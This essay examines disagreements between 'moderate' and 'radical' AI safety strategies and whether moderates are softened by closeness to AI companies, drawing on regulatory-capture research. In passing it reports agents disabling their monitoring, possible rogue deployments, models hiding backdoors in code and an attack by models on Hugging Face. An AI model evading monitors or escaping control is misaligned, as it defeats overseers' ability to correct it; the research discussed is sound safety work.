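# Moderate and radical strategies on AI existential risk, and whether moderates grow too friendly to AI companies

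## What makes a strategy moderate or radical

Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The worry centres on firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable AI models and increasingly run them as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. METR, a nonprofit that tests these agents, expects AI systems to eventually do most of what humans can do, from running profitable businesses to developing new technologies. People could then lose control of systems that are broadly more capable than they are and pursue goals that conflict with theirs. METR worries that this will happen even though hardly anyone wants it, because the people in charge miss the danger, or see it and fail to coordinate. The most extreme form of such AI is superintelligence,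 which is more intelligent than humans in every domain.

People who take existential risk from AI seriously disagree about what to do. Some work on relatively cheap safety measures and try to get AI companies to adopt them. Others campaign for a ban or for a pause, which would halt the training of more capable models. Critics often say the first group spends so much time with company staff that it becomes too friendly to the companies. Buck Shlegeris, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, granted this in August 2025 but said that arguing with well-informed people all day is a huge advantage for one's judgement. His essay called the two groups "moderates" and "radicals", and much of the discussion below it was about whether those names fit anyone.

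Broad descriptions of the AI debate can group moderates and radicals together. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a September 2026 guide for newcomers, divides the debate into factions such as accelerationists, "safetyists" (people who fear catastrophe and call for regulation) and effective altruists (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money). A moderate and a radical could both belong to either of the last two.

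### Four organisations and what they do all week

Redwood Research, in Berkeley, works mainly on AI control. Its researchers assume that a model may be trying to deceive its developers, and look for monitoring that would still catch it. In an early experiment, they had GPT-4 play the deceptive model and tested ways of spotting the backdoors it hid in code. *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*, Redwood's public account of its work, lists Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies the organisation advises. A Redwood employee and a METR employee also spent three weeks stress-testing the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. Redwood's blog also carries criticism of AI companies. Recent posts complain that nobody outside Google DeepMind can tell whether it deliberately trains on its models' written reasoning, and question whether OpenAI is dealing properly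 with agents that keep disabling their monitoring.

METR's staff do something closer to inspection. According to METR's list of its 2026 work, they evaluated an OpenAI model before release and reviewed Anthropic's own risk reports, and one staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), written with access to non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the assessors concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", copies running outside their developers' control, but could not have made them hard to shut down. Because this work involves secrets, staff sort information into six levels of confidentiality, and those who work on an unreleased model refer to it only by codename, according to METR's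 *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026).

PauseAI is a federation of volunteers. PauseAI Global asks for a pause on the most powerful systems until binding international safety standards are in place. It does not ask for a permanent stop, and it denies being anti-technology. Miller (2026), in *One Year of PauseAI UK*, gives local groups three jobs: repeatedly deliver a standard talk on AI risk to different audiences, get as many members as possible to meet their MP, and advertise protests and arrange transport to them. PauseAI's guide for organisers adds flyering, film screenings and workshops on writing letters to newspapers. In February 2026 the UK chapter, which runs on about £100,000 a year, helped to organise a march of around 300 people past OpenAI's London offices. PauseAI US invited volunteers to Washington that April for four days of lobbying lessons and meetings with congressional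 offices (*PauseCon US*).

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the older of the two radical organisations and began with mathematical research on making AI safe. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably rank above research. It now works largely on communications and what it calls technical governance research. Its communications staff helped to launch *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and in 2026 MIRI started a news channel called AI StopWatch. Even though MIRI is radical, its governance work is much less public and is written for specialists. It includes memos on what Chinese officials have said about AI governance, and Miller writes that PauseAI UK generally leaves draft treaty texts and enforcement details to organisations such as MIRI.

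### Shlegeris's definition

Shlegeris (2025), in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, distinguishes radicals from moderates by the cost of the measures they seek. Radicals, such as PauseAI and MIRI, advocate "costly restrictions on how AI is developed now and in the future". Moderates, including Shlegeris, look for relatively cheap things that AI companies could do about the risk on a low budget, and for ways to get the companies to raise that budget a little. "Epistemic" in the title refers to the habits and incentives that make someone's beliefs more or less accurate. Shlegeris warned at the top that his categories were "probably kind of dumb/misleading", and said in the comments that he wrote the piece in about twenty minutes.

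Shlegeris defines moderate and radical strategies by how much they demand, but the advantages he claims for moderates come mostly from the people they deal with, such as listeners who notice bluffing and people they can speak to frankly in private. Near the end he acknowledges that he "mostly conflated 'being a moderate' with 'working with people at AI companies'". He says a person could also be a moderate by pressing for extremely mild regulation or for small changes in how a government behaves. He defends the conflation by arguing that a small, cheap action is usually easier to take straight to the company, or to do oneself by starting a nonprofit, than to achieve by persuading uninformed people to demand it. He adds that many of the same advantages apply to lobbying officials for a minor change, because the lobbyist has to argue with people who know very well how government works.

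That defence is reasonable for the typical case, but it doesn't cover every radical or every moderate. PauseAI UK is currently seeking an amendment to a British cyber-security bill so that the UK's AI Security Institute is told about cyberattacks that use AI in novel ways. Miller describes the amendment as low in cost. Judged by cost, it is a moderate's request, though it comes from an organisation with "pause" in its name. Among moderates, Shlegeris points out that he works outside the AI companies. He thinks that a job inside one carries substantial risks for a person's epistemics, and he distinguishes those risks from the risks of working towards marginal changes. A critic of moderates may have either kind of risk in mind.

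### Five things that the labels run together

The comments under the essay show that "moderate" and "radical" cover at least five things that vary separately: how large someone thinks the risk is, how certain they are of that, how much they demand, whom they address, and how close they are to the AI companies.

Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, started the argument over belief. He asked how the moderates around Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had come to take seriously a median forecast of 2050 for human-level AI and a 5% estimate of the risk, and proposed that such people are selected for believing nice-sounding things. Another commenter replied that people can be moderate in their beliefs or in their strategies, and that Yudkowsky was attacking moderate beliefs while Shlegeris had defended moderate strategies. The commenter said his own political beliefs are a ridiculous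 assortment, many of them far outside the mainstream, yet he votes for whichever party's candidate seems less bad that year. Shlegeris added that his label didn't apply in 2020, when the forecast came out, because people weren't yet pressing companies for concrete changes to their safety practices.

Shlegeris, for example, describes the AI companies as "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world". One reader declined to call his views moderate because they include making deals with misaligned AIs and sometimes paying them in pieces of the observable universe. Experts' beliefs also don't fall into two sets. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, reports more opposition to the standard views than the interviewer expected, and a field that looked more divided than an outsider might infer.

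It is easy to confuse how certain people are with how high they think the risk is, because they express both as a percentage. Two people may both put the risk at 20%, one after years of study and the other because they have no idea, but a good new argument ought to move the second person further. Moderates are not the only ones who object to false precision. Yudkowsky scoffs at Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of doom at 99.9999%, though another commenter asked for proof that Yampolskiy wasn't simply reporting what he believes. A person who is tentative about everything may still favour a pause, just as engineers close a bridge they only suspect is unsafe.

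Shlegeris's definition measures how much someone demands. PauseAI's main demand is very large. Miller describes a global pause under an international agency, which would decide when anyone may safely develop more powerful systems. Any sufficiently large group of countries could veto the deployment of superhuman AI. In the same chapter, Miller also calls for a liability law for AI developers, arguing that it is the most useful legislation Britain could realistically pass in the short term. An organisation can make both large and small demands, and the small ones may well help it get meetings with decision-makers.

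A commenter on Shlegeris's essay proposed a grid that classifies strategies by their audience and the size of their demands. A technocratic approach addresses people who know the details, while a democratic one addresses people who know the details less well but may have a better sense of the wider effects. Either approach can make a small or large demand, and it is easy to think of examples of all four combinations.

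| | Small demand | Large demand |
|---|---|---|
| Technocratic | Redwood Research advises a company on monitoring its agents | MIRI drafts the text of a treaty |
| Democratic | PauseAI UK gets politicians to sign a letter about Google DeepMind's broken testing commitments | PauseAI UK marches for a global pause |

Shlegeris's two labels leave out the technocratic radical in the top right box. A commenter who had worked at OpenAI said that big changes inside a company depend much more on coalitions than on technical knowledge. In his view, someone who wants large reforms from the inside has to form alliances and sound confident, much as a campaigner does, so the advantages Shlegeris describes go to people who ask for small things. Another commenter, who admitted to never having really worked at a big company, suspected that this is only because people there are usually attuned to the details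 already, and that the details would become a bigger obstacle if someone got them badly wrong. The former OpenAI employee replied that technical detail does least to settle the big changes. Whether to replace the chief executive or move the headquarters to London depends mostly on coalitions and broad intuitions, while the choice of which of two training runs to start is easier to argue on technical grounds and matters for less long. Both commenters relied on experience and guesswork, but it seems likely that a technocratic radical gets only part of the benefit.

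The last of the five is distance from the companies, which is a matter of degree. An employee has none, and the METR staff member who spent three weeks inside Anthropic had very little. Shlegeris advises from outside, and a PauseAI volunteer in Leeds may never have met anyone who trains a model. The charge of growing too friendly is about this distance, and has little to do with how much anyone demands. A moderate who deals only with civil servants might be captured in some other way (coming to share the outlook of the people one is meant to check), but is unlikely to be captured by Anthropic. Similarly, the worry that campaigning makes people careless is about audience, and wouldn't obviously apply to someone who spends the year on treaty verification.

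### Whether "radical" begs the question

Several readers disliked the word "radical". One said that he couldn't think of a time he'd be happy to be called a radical, and that the label made the debate unfair. Another, commenting on Shlegeris's essay, argued that calling a strategy radical presupposes that people have overestimated the risk. If everyone agreed that AI was about to kill them, few would call it radical to stop developing it, however much political upheaval that took.

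Shlegeris's definition sounds neutral because it is based on cost, but people judge whether a cost is extreme by what it would achieve. A worldwide halt to AI training would seem extreme if the existential risk were one in ten thousand, but rather timid if it were one in two. Ordinary usage also shifts with the news. In September 2026, as Texas Public Radio reported, Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause, the heads of Anthropic and other AI companies called for a slowdown, and the chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia pushed back, none of which reduced the cost of a pause. Miller uses "moderate" in yet another sense, describing PauseAI UK's members as "relatively moderate" and its tone as more measured than a typical advocacy group's.

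The suggested replacements also have problems. The former OpenAI employee preferred "marginalists" and "revolutionaries", which describe the size of the change each side wants without implying that one side is saner. Someone else suggested "marginalists" and "reformers". A third person pointed out that the left has long argued about "reformers" and "revolutionaries", and in that debate the reformers are the cautious side, whereas here they would be the radical one. Without a better pair, "moderate" and "radical" are usable if a moderate is someone who works for relatively cheap safety measures that companies or governments could adopt now, and a radical is someone who campaigns for costly restrictions such as a pause or a ban. Under these definitions, neither word describes a person's beliefs or social ties.

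### Tegmark's camps and the two plans

Two months after Shlegeris's essay, Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and prominent campaigner against superintelligence, divided the community differently in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* His Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members argue that capitalism, China or the lack of regulation makes superintelligence inevitable, so their own company or country should get there first. Camp B holds that nobody should race. Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to favour binding standards like those that keep a new medicine off the market until independent experts have approved it. Tegmark cited two public statements as evidence for the split. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but when he offered the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence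 to the chief executive of every leading American AI company, none signed.

Tegmark sorts people by whether they endorse the race, which is different from sorting them into moderates and radicals, since many moderates don't endorse it. Someone can make monitoring cheaper, in case a company builds something dangerous, without arguing that the company should build it. Working at an AI company doesn't show whether someone endorses the race either. Tegmark mentions a person at a top company who told him he would sign the 2025 statement if it weren't for his career. In the comments, an OpenAI employee said he disagreed with the statement because it was too vague to base a law on, but encouraged any colleague who agreed with it to sign.

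The main objection was to the question in the title. One commenter thought the distinction roughly matched a real divide but worried that asking people to pick a side would entrench the groups and leave less room for nuanced views. He added that sorting people into these camps obscures the difference between "never build superintelligence" and "don't build it until it can be done safely". Others answered that this difference doesn't matter in practice yet, because PauseAI and a more absolute group called Stop AI would want the same things done tomorrow and would disagree only after a moratorium. A more combative defender of Tegmark said the old, vague alliance was the problem, since it combined people who want to prevent superintelligence with people who don't.

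Two commenters also used "camp" in different senses. One proposed a third camp of people unsure enough to want both approaches funded, and the other called this group "fake" because hardly anyone who claims the position acts on it. The first was mapping positions, while the second was describing clusters of people who share funders, parties and job openings. Mapping positions is useful for assessing arguments, since an argument's merit doesn't depend on who makes it. Describing clusters is useful for understanding how people's surroundings bend their judgement, because their friends and salaries come from the cluster they belong to.

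*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark by a self-described pessimist about alignment (the problem of getting an AI to want what its makers want), divides the work into two plans instead of dividing people into camps. Plan 1 is to get international coordination to stop the race and to build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make things go as well as possible even if the race continues. People who expect a race to end in disaster will lean towards Plan 1, and people who think a little safety effort would go a long way will lean towards Plan 2, but nobody has to want the other plan to fail. The post also suggests that donors should often fund the plan they have less hope in. Plan 2 seems to get far more funding, so an extra pound might do more good if spent on Plan 1, even in the view of someone who has more hope in Plan 2. This argument depends entirely on the funding gap, and the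 post gives only an impression of that gap, without figures.

The pessimist gives a social explanation for the lack of support. Some people who work on Plan 2 are sincere, but they share communities with others who are moved by status more than they realise and have persuaded themselves that their own company must get there first. Conformity makes the sincere ones reluctant to say in public that stopping would be good, and asking "which side are you on?" would push them closer to the others. In the comments under *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a sceptic doubted that many such sincere people exist. Another commenter replied that he had talked to a few, and that some people follow every step of the case for disaster but don't find certain steps convincing. He said he was no more than 75% confident himself in any of several such steps, including that an AI's abilities would explode suddenly and that it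 would have no kindness towards humans at all. People like that disagree about how certain the case is, and a demand to choose a camp doesn't let them express their uncertainty.

### Three hard cases

One of Shlegeris's readers imagines donating to PauseAI, or joining a protest with one of the milder signs, while caring a great deal what well-informed supporters of Anthropic's strategy think. He would try to state their case well enough that they would accept it as their own, and he would mind if they thought him ignorant. His demands would make him a radical, but he could keep some of the benefits that Shlegeris attributes only to moderates, because the people he wants to influence are not the people whose criticism he fears. The word "audience" can refer to either group, and for most campaigners the two are probably the same. This position is also hard to maintain. A PauseAI volunteer with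 a background in machine learning wrote that his group had considered how Google DeepMind's staff would feel when it campaigned over the company's broken testing commitments, but that he struggled to get two-way conversation with people at the leading companies.

The same reader raised the case of someone who seeks a pause by convincing Anthropic's leadership that their strategy is mistaken. This person makes a radical demand while in close contact with the people a moderate would try to persuade. PauseAI already has a roughly similar plan. Nearly all the chips used for training pass through Nvidia, TSMC and the lithography firm ASML, and PauseAI's *Theory of Change* proposes lobbying those companies, and the governments with leverage over them, because a halt at any one of the three would halt the industry. Anyone who tried this approach would face informed objections every day. They would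 also need to stay on good terms with the company, which would expose them to whatever softening effect such contact has.

Some researchers think doom is likely but still work on modest measures. One commenter under Tegmark's post suspects that the campaign to stop the race will fail, and aims his technical ideas at keeping the racers from killing everyone. A commenter under *Plan 1 and Plan 2* makes a respectable argument for this approach, which is that what to work on should depend more on what others are neglecting than on which outcome seems most likely. A pessimist who finds nobody preparing for the lucky case therefore has reason to prepare for it. Such a pessimist is a moderate by the definition, despite having a bleaker view than many protesters. Shlegeris attributes part of his own difference from the radicals to specialisation, since he likes detailed argument with sceptical, well-informed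 people. He is also excited about many radical projects and can imagine working on one himself.

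## How friendship and shared outlook could soften moderates

In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Shlegeris briefly conceded the charge that moderates grow too friendly to AI companies. One commenter thought this deserved more attention because friendliness itself has large effects on what people believe. The commenter wrote that the better you know people and the more time you spend with them, the harder it is to see them as doing harm. The commenter suspected that this was the most fundamental cause of regulatory capture, more so than the hope of a job in the industry.

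### What counts as capture

Capture happens when someone meant to check an industry comes to serve its interests or share its outlook. Most research on it concerns government agencies. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use a narrower definition, under which an industry captures its regulator when it deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They think people see capture far too readily. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney thought the commission overseeing the railways could be useful to them, and that the older it got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have often cited the letter as evidence that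 the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it contains only a prediction, and that Olney may have had an interest in making it.

In their view, anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest is, in terms that others could prove wrong. The accuser should then show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended this shift and did enough to cause a good part of it. This is very hard. The closest thing they know to a proven case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a defunct US agency that controlled which airlines could enter the market, and they have doubts even about that one. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book, Wallach calls the popular idea of capture "rather undisciplined".

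This standard is even harder to meet when the accused is a moderate. Redwood Research and METR are not regulators and can't forbid anything, so a company could only capture their advice and their public verdicts. Moderates and radicals also disagree about what an unsoftened moderate would advise. A PauseAI volunteer might take Redwood's failure to demand a pause as a symptom of capture, while Redwood's staff would say that they have a different view of what is likely to work. To show a shift, the accuser would have to compare what a moderate asked for before and after working with a company. The accuser would also struggle to show intent, because people can become friends without anyone at Anthropic having planned it.

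Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, an industry's influence makes regulation less useful, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, it would be better to abolish the regulation or replace both it and the agency. They expect weak capture to be fairly common. The same distinction applies to moderates. An outside tester who is too polite about a company's intentions but still finds the gaps in its monitoring is useful, and the right response would be to make the tester less polite. A critic who wants moderates to give up their work needs to show something much closer to strong capture.

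### Identity, status and relationships

The friendship argument is mostly about cultural capture, a form of influence that works without payment or threat and that Kwak (2014) named in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*. Kwak, a law professor, wanted to know why American banking regulators had so often sided with the banks in the two decades around the crisis that began in 2007. He thought the usual explanations were incomplete. Regulators can act out of greed or follow their own view of the public interest, but something also has to shape that view. He suggested that regulators are more likely to adopt the positions of people they see as part of their own group or as having higher status, and of friends and others in their social networks.

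These three channels can operate together or separately. Kwak imagines an agency employee meeting a lawyer for an investment bank. They went to the same law school, the lawyer earns several times as much, and their children may go to school together. If the employee identifies strongly as a civil servant, the shared law school may not matter, but the two will still see each other at their children's school. An outside evaluator of AI models could easily be in a similar position. A researcher at the AI company may have read the same forums as the evaluator when young, may have written papers the evaluator admires, and may live with one of the evaluator's friends.

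Kwak's best evidence for the first two channels comes from experiments in which money can't explain the favouritism. When experimenters sort strangers into groups at random or by some trivial trait, people give more to members of their own group, reward them more readily and punish them less. Participants in a training programme for Swiss army officers trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though they had been assigned at random. In another study, experimenters labelled some people "stars", supposedly for their scores in a trivia quiz but in effect at random, and the stars received better offers in a bargaining game. Random assignment rules out the explanation that people joined a group because they already liked its members. But splitting small sums with strangers is quite different from assessing an AI company. The studies make it plausible that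 an assessor would give friends the benefit of the doubt, but they don't show how much that would change a report that colleagues check and critics read.

Kwak adds that status has more influence where people have trouble learning things on their own. That fits AI companies quite well, since much of what matters about their models is secret. An outsider who can't check a claim about an unreleased model will probably trust the person with the impressive record.

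The commenter's own example also doesn't involve pay. Republican appointees to the US Supreme Court tend to drift left as they age, possibly because they live in Washington, where most of their friends are liberal. Justices hold office for life, so they have no future employer to please. But the drift could have other causes, such as presidents misjudging their nominees, and the effect of friendship is hard to isolate because justices aren't randomly assigned to social circles.

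Evidence from banking is closer to the case of the AI companies, but it is weaker. American regulators usually station employees inside the largest financial institutions. Kwak describes a visit to one bank in 2010 by staff who were setting up a new consumer protection bureau. A bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person said, and named the bank's existing regulator as his employer. The remark suggests that this examiner felt he belonged with the bank, but he may only have meant that he hadn't come with the visitors, and it doesn't show that he examined the bank any less strictly. Kwak also cites Adair Turner, then chair of Britain's Financial Services Authority, who described regulators as working with a bank to solve problems when they should have been enforcing the rules. That is closer to what critics fear from moderates,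 but it is one official's impression.

Kwak admits that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome. There were respectable arguments for bank deregulation at the time, and a policy that ends badly may still have been a reasonable bet. Two years later, in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) fully granted the critics' point, acknowledging that regulatory decisions always have more than one sufficient cause and that there is hardly any data on things like whose children go to school together. His reply in the earlier chapter was that ignoring cultural capture would leave regulators protected only against bribery. That justifies precautions but gives little reason to conclude that any particular person has been captured.

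Regulators also can't avoid contact with the firms they oversee. CFA Institute's *Corrupt or Collaborative*, an assessment of relations between financial regulators and firms, notes that the firms know more than the regulators do. Regulators therefore need a great deal of contact to do their jobs, which makes it hard to say objectively whether these relationships are essential or corrupting. Similarly, the METR staff member who found new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring could hardly have done so without close contact with the company.

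Identity can also protect a regulator from capture by industry. Kwak contrasts the banking agencies with the Environmental Protection Agency, which people often cite as a regulator that has avoided capture. Before 2010, hardly anyone became a bank regulator to protect consumers, whereas people who join the EPA tend to have strong views about the environment. Most AI moderates entered the field because they feared a catastrophe, so in this respect they resemble the EPA's staff more than the bank regulators. The comparison is limited, though, because many people inside the AI companies entered for the same reason. Safety researchers at AI companies describe themselves as people who work on existential risk, while managers at chemical companies don't usually describe themselves as environmentalists. A moderate who identifies with people who work on existential risk is therefore identifying partly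 with company employees.

### The friendship argument step by step

The argument is that people who regularly meet company staff come to like them, and then find it uncomfortable to think of the staff's work as harmful. They can relieve this discomfort most easily by judging the work more kindly, which leads them to ask the company for less.

Contact with AI companies may not make people much friendlier to them. Shlegeris says it has made his anger at the companies more nuanced, and he attributes their conduct to "ignorance, greed, and contemptible personal ambition". He also describes many of their employees as intelligent and well-meaning, which could be a sign of softening or could simply be accurate. The commenter who raised the problem expected it to vary a lot between people, perhaps with how agreeable they are, and acknowledged that it might not affect Shlegeris much.

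Even if moderates are unusually fond of the companies, they may have been so from the start. A person who thinks of Anthropic's staff as villains is unlikely to apply for a job that involves meeting them every week. If contact causes the fondness, an organisation could move its people between companies or limit how long they stay at one. If selection causes it, moving people wouldn't help, and the organisation should hire some people who are sceptical of the companies. The Swiss platoons suggest that contact and shared membership have some effect of their own, but they can't show which cause matters more among AI moderates. Shlegeris's taste for arguing with sceptics is also a kind of selection, though it wouldn't obviously make anyone gentle.

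The step from liking people to feeling uncomfortable is the most doubtful. Another commenter pointed out that moderates mostly deal with safety researchers, "who are not generally doing bad things". A moderate can like someone whose job is to catch misbehaving models without overlooking anything. The commenter thought there might be a weaker, indirect effect, in which working alongside colleagues who make models more capable distorts safety researchers' judgement, and moderates pick up the distortion from them. The person who had raised the problem accepted this as a fair point.

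The strength of the friendship argument depends on what safety staff accomplish. Some critics believe that much of the safety work at the leading companies hides bad behaviour in released models without removing its cause, which makes the models easier to sell. If they are right, friendship with safety staff would bias a moderate, who would be reluctant to notice that a friend's career was doing harm. People who think that safety work mostly helps will see little harm for a moderate to overlook. The friendship argument therefore can't settle the dispute over safety work, because it already assumes an answer to it.

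People can also deal with discomfort without judging the work more kindly. They can tell a friend in private that the friend's employer is reckless, think well of a person and badly of the project, as many people do with relatives in politics, or end the relationship. The pressure towards a kinder judgement is probably real, but it would be strongest where people have the most to lose by choosing these alternatives, and an employee has more to lose than an outside adviser. This fits Shlegeris's distinction between working with a company and working inside one, and Kwak's sources give it some support. Economic research on identity finds that people who think of themselves as company insiders work harder than their pay alone would predict. A METR evaluator who visits for three weeks has less reason to think of themselves as an insider, though one who stayed for a year might.

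Judging a company more kindly may not change what a moderate asks it to do. Shlegeris's list of cheap safety measures would be much the same whatever he thought of the chief executive, because it depends on what the measures cost and what they catch. Softening should show up more in overall verdicts, such as whether a company is behaving responsibly or whether people should work there. Redwood also continues to criticise Google DeepMind in public while advising it. This is evidence against the crudest version of the argument, in which moderates stop criticising their friends, but it doesn't rule out that they criticise them about smaller things.

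### When the feedback comes from the company

Another argument in the same discussion is that moderates could come to share the companies' outlook even if they disliked everyone who works there. Shlegeris values company staff because they notice weak arguments. A commenter agreed that this keeps moderates grounded, but only in "reality as interpreted by people at AI companies". To persuade these people, a moderate has to learn what they take for granted, which descriptions of the problem appeal to them, and which constraints they treat as fixed. A moderate who does this for long enough will tend to see the problem much as they do, and will share their blind spots.

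Suppose a moderate proposes having a second model check every action an agent takes. The company's engineers object that this would slow the agent down and that most of the alarms would be false, so the moderate improves the proposal and comes back with better numbers. Shlegeris praises this process, and it works. But nobody in those meetings is likely to ask whether the company should release the agent at all this year, so even after thirty of them the moderate will have learned a great deal about false alarms without any practice in thinking about the release.

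Kwak quotes the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, who distinguishes two ways an agency acting in good faith can still be captured. It may depend on companies for information it can't check, or it may come to see the world as the companies do. Better access would help with the first problem but might make the second worse, since it would mean spending more time with the same people.

The friendship and feedback arguments predict different things, so in principle they can be told apart. If friendship is the problem, a moderate who knows many people at Anthropic and nobody at Meta should judge Anthropic more leniently than Meta for the same conduct. A moderate influenced by feedback should instead treat the two companies alike but accept assumptions they share, such as that each must keep up with its competitors. Redwood's complaints about Google DeepMind are hard to explain by friendship but fit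 the feedback argument quite well, because they concern how a company trains and monitors its models, which company staff would see as a reasonable thing to argue about.

Some of the companies' constraints are real. Advice that ignores them is useless, and an outsider who has never heard them explained is likely to mistake them for excuses. But people inside the companies have trouble telling a real constraint from an assumption held out of habit. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for slower progress. This would have surprised an adviser who had absorbed the idea that no leading company would ever consider slowing down. But Altman's offer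 depended on the rivals, and people at the companies feared that an agreement among themselves could break antitrust law. They also worried about Chinese competitors. The constraint was therefore only partly a matter of will, and a moderate who talked only to company staff would have found it hard to say in advance which part.

### Earlier versions of the charge

People were making fun of the closeness between AI safety and AI companies well before Shlegeris's essay. In 2022 a popular blogger asked readers to imagine a single "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Shell worked on fossil fuel capabilities, Greenpeace worked on fossil fuel safety, and everyone went to the same parties. Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. The blogger said AI safety really did work like this.

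After making the joke, the blogger defended the arrangement and called the case for turning against the AI companies "pretty slim". The blogger argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would mostly hurt those capable of shame, which at the time meant OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and would hand the lead to companies that cared less. It might also turn AI researchers against safety, just as Texas oilmen dislike environmentalists. And the companies had been nice to the safety community and paid for safety teams that did good work.

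Most of these reasons would be just as good or bad coming from someone who had never been to one of the parties. The exception is the last, because friendship would make it hard to judge whether the companies have been nice and whether their safety teams do good work. The blogger's history of the companies also complicates the comparison with regulators. People worried about AI safety helped to found DeepMind and OpenAI, and former OpenAI safety researchers founded Anthropic. Critics and companies therefore partly grew out of the same group of friends, whereas the word "capture" suggests that an industry drew its critics in from outside. It would be more accurate to ask whether the critics ever separated from the industry.

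In early 2025, after a forum post suggested that safety-minded people should take jobs at AI companies, the executive director of PauseAI US predicted that out of ten researchers who did so, "generously" one would remain committed to safety and make a difference. The rest would drift towards the company's values, and some would make their friends less willing to oppose the company. The estimate came from the director's earlier work on wild animal welfare, which had considered whether sympathetic people should take jobs in US agencies such as the Fish and Wildlife Service to nudge them when the time came. After some interviews and a look at historical cases, the director decided against the idea.

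So the figure is an informed guess by someone with a strong view. Nobody counted researchers who joined AI companies and checked what they believed years later. The estimate is also about employees, so it is weak evidence about outside advisers. Another participant in the discussion was more optimistic, guessing that significantly more than a tenth of the effective altruists who took well-paid jobs to give money away had kept their values. This participant admitted to having no data, and noted that a finance firm's aims are merely unrelated to the altruists' aims, while an AI company's may be opposed to them. Someone else proposed asking friends to watch for signs of drift and intervene. The director replied that this underestimated the imbalance between a small community and some of the most valuable companies in the world.

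A smaller exchange in that discussion shows why Carpenter and Moss want accusers to commit themselves in advance. The director had said that effective altruists' attachment to Anthropic shielded it from scrutiny, and someone offered a critical post as a counterexample. The director replied that the post had the word "maybe" in its title, and that anyone who considered it scrutiny was evidence of the problem. The director may be right, but if mild criticism and silence both count as evidence of capture, only people who already agree with PauseAI can be cleared of it.

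### Coxon's resignation

Some employees of AI companies have spoken out about the risks of AI, although they should be the softest of all if closeness to a company softened people as much as critics fear. In the second week of September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times reported that one of his colleagues wrote in a group chat that Coxon had said what they had all been saying, and another wrote that he had taken the group chat public. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Workers had already signed many open letters. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also spoke out, and some staff urged their executives to pause.

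This is hard to reconcile with the idea that years among AI company staff make people stop believing in the danger. Some of these employees had strong social reasons to relax, yet were evidently terrified. Their friendships may even have helped sustain their fear, since they discussed it in private chats and over dinner. In Kwak's relationship channel, people pick up whatever others in their network believe, so a moderate whose friends at Anthropic were in that group chat might well have become more alarmed by knowing them.

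But believing that AI is dangerous is different from believing that one's own employer is doing wrong, and the friendship argument is mainly about the second belief. Hubinger gave a probability for AI in general. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind said he was worried that AI would kill us all. Of the four researchers whose statements the newspaper reported, only Coxon, who was leaving his company, accused it by name. The other three may have thought their companies were behaving as well as anyone could, or may have been sparing their colleagues. They also had jobs to lose, a motive unrelated to friendship.

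We also can't infer from these interviews what the typical employee thinks, because the newspaper talked to only a dozen people across several companies, and employees who are content have little reason to tell a reporter so. But silent employees aren't necessarily content. The private chats suggest that Coxon's colleagues had agreed with him for some time without saying so publicly. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, thought people had kept quiet because they were scared of seeming too alarmist or extreme. If he is right, the pressure of status and belonging affected what they said much more than what they believed.

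Coxon described his decision to leave as "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that eventually snapped, and said that the July attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face had added to his fears. Leaving relieved his discomfort, and it is one of the options that people who make the friendship argument tend to overlook. For moderates outside the companies, the biggest worry may be that friends tell them about such fears in confidence, which makes the fears awkward to repeat.

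## How money, access and careers could bind moderates

Coxon's colleagues had privately agreed with him for some time before he spoke out, and a moderate who needs a company's cooperation may be in a similar position. Dependence on a company for money, access, data or future jobs can keep moderates quiet without changing their opinion of it, whereas friendship supposedly works by changing that opinion. A moderate who dislikes everyone at OpenAI and judges the company accurately may still keep quiet because OpenAI can withdraw their access.

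Suppose an outside evaluator has reason to think that a company's executives overrule its safety staff. The evaluator might decide that this is normal and nothing to worry about, which would be a distorted belief. Or they might worry about it and tell their friends but leave it out of the report, which would distort only what they say publicly. Or they might spend the year measuring false alarms, because the company readily shares that data, and never look at how the executives behave. That would be a distorted choice of what to study, even if every finding in the report were true.

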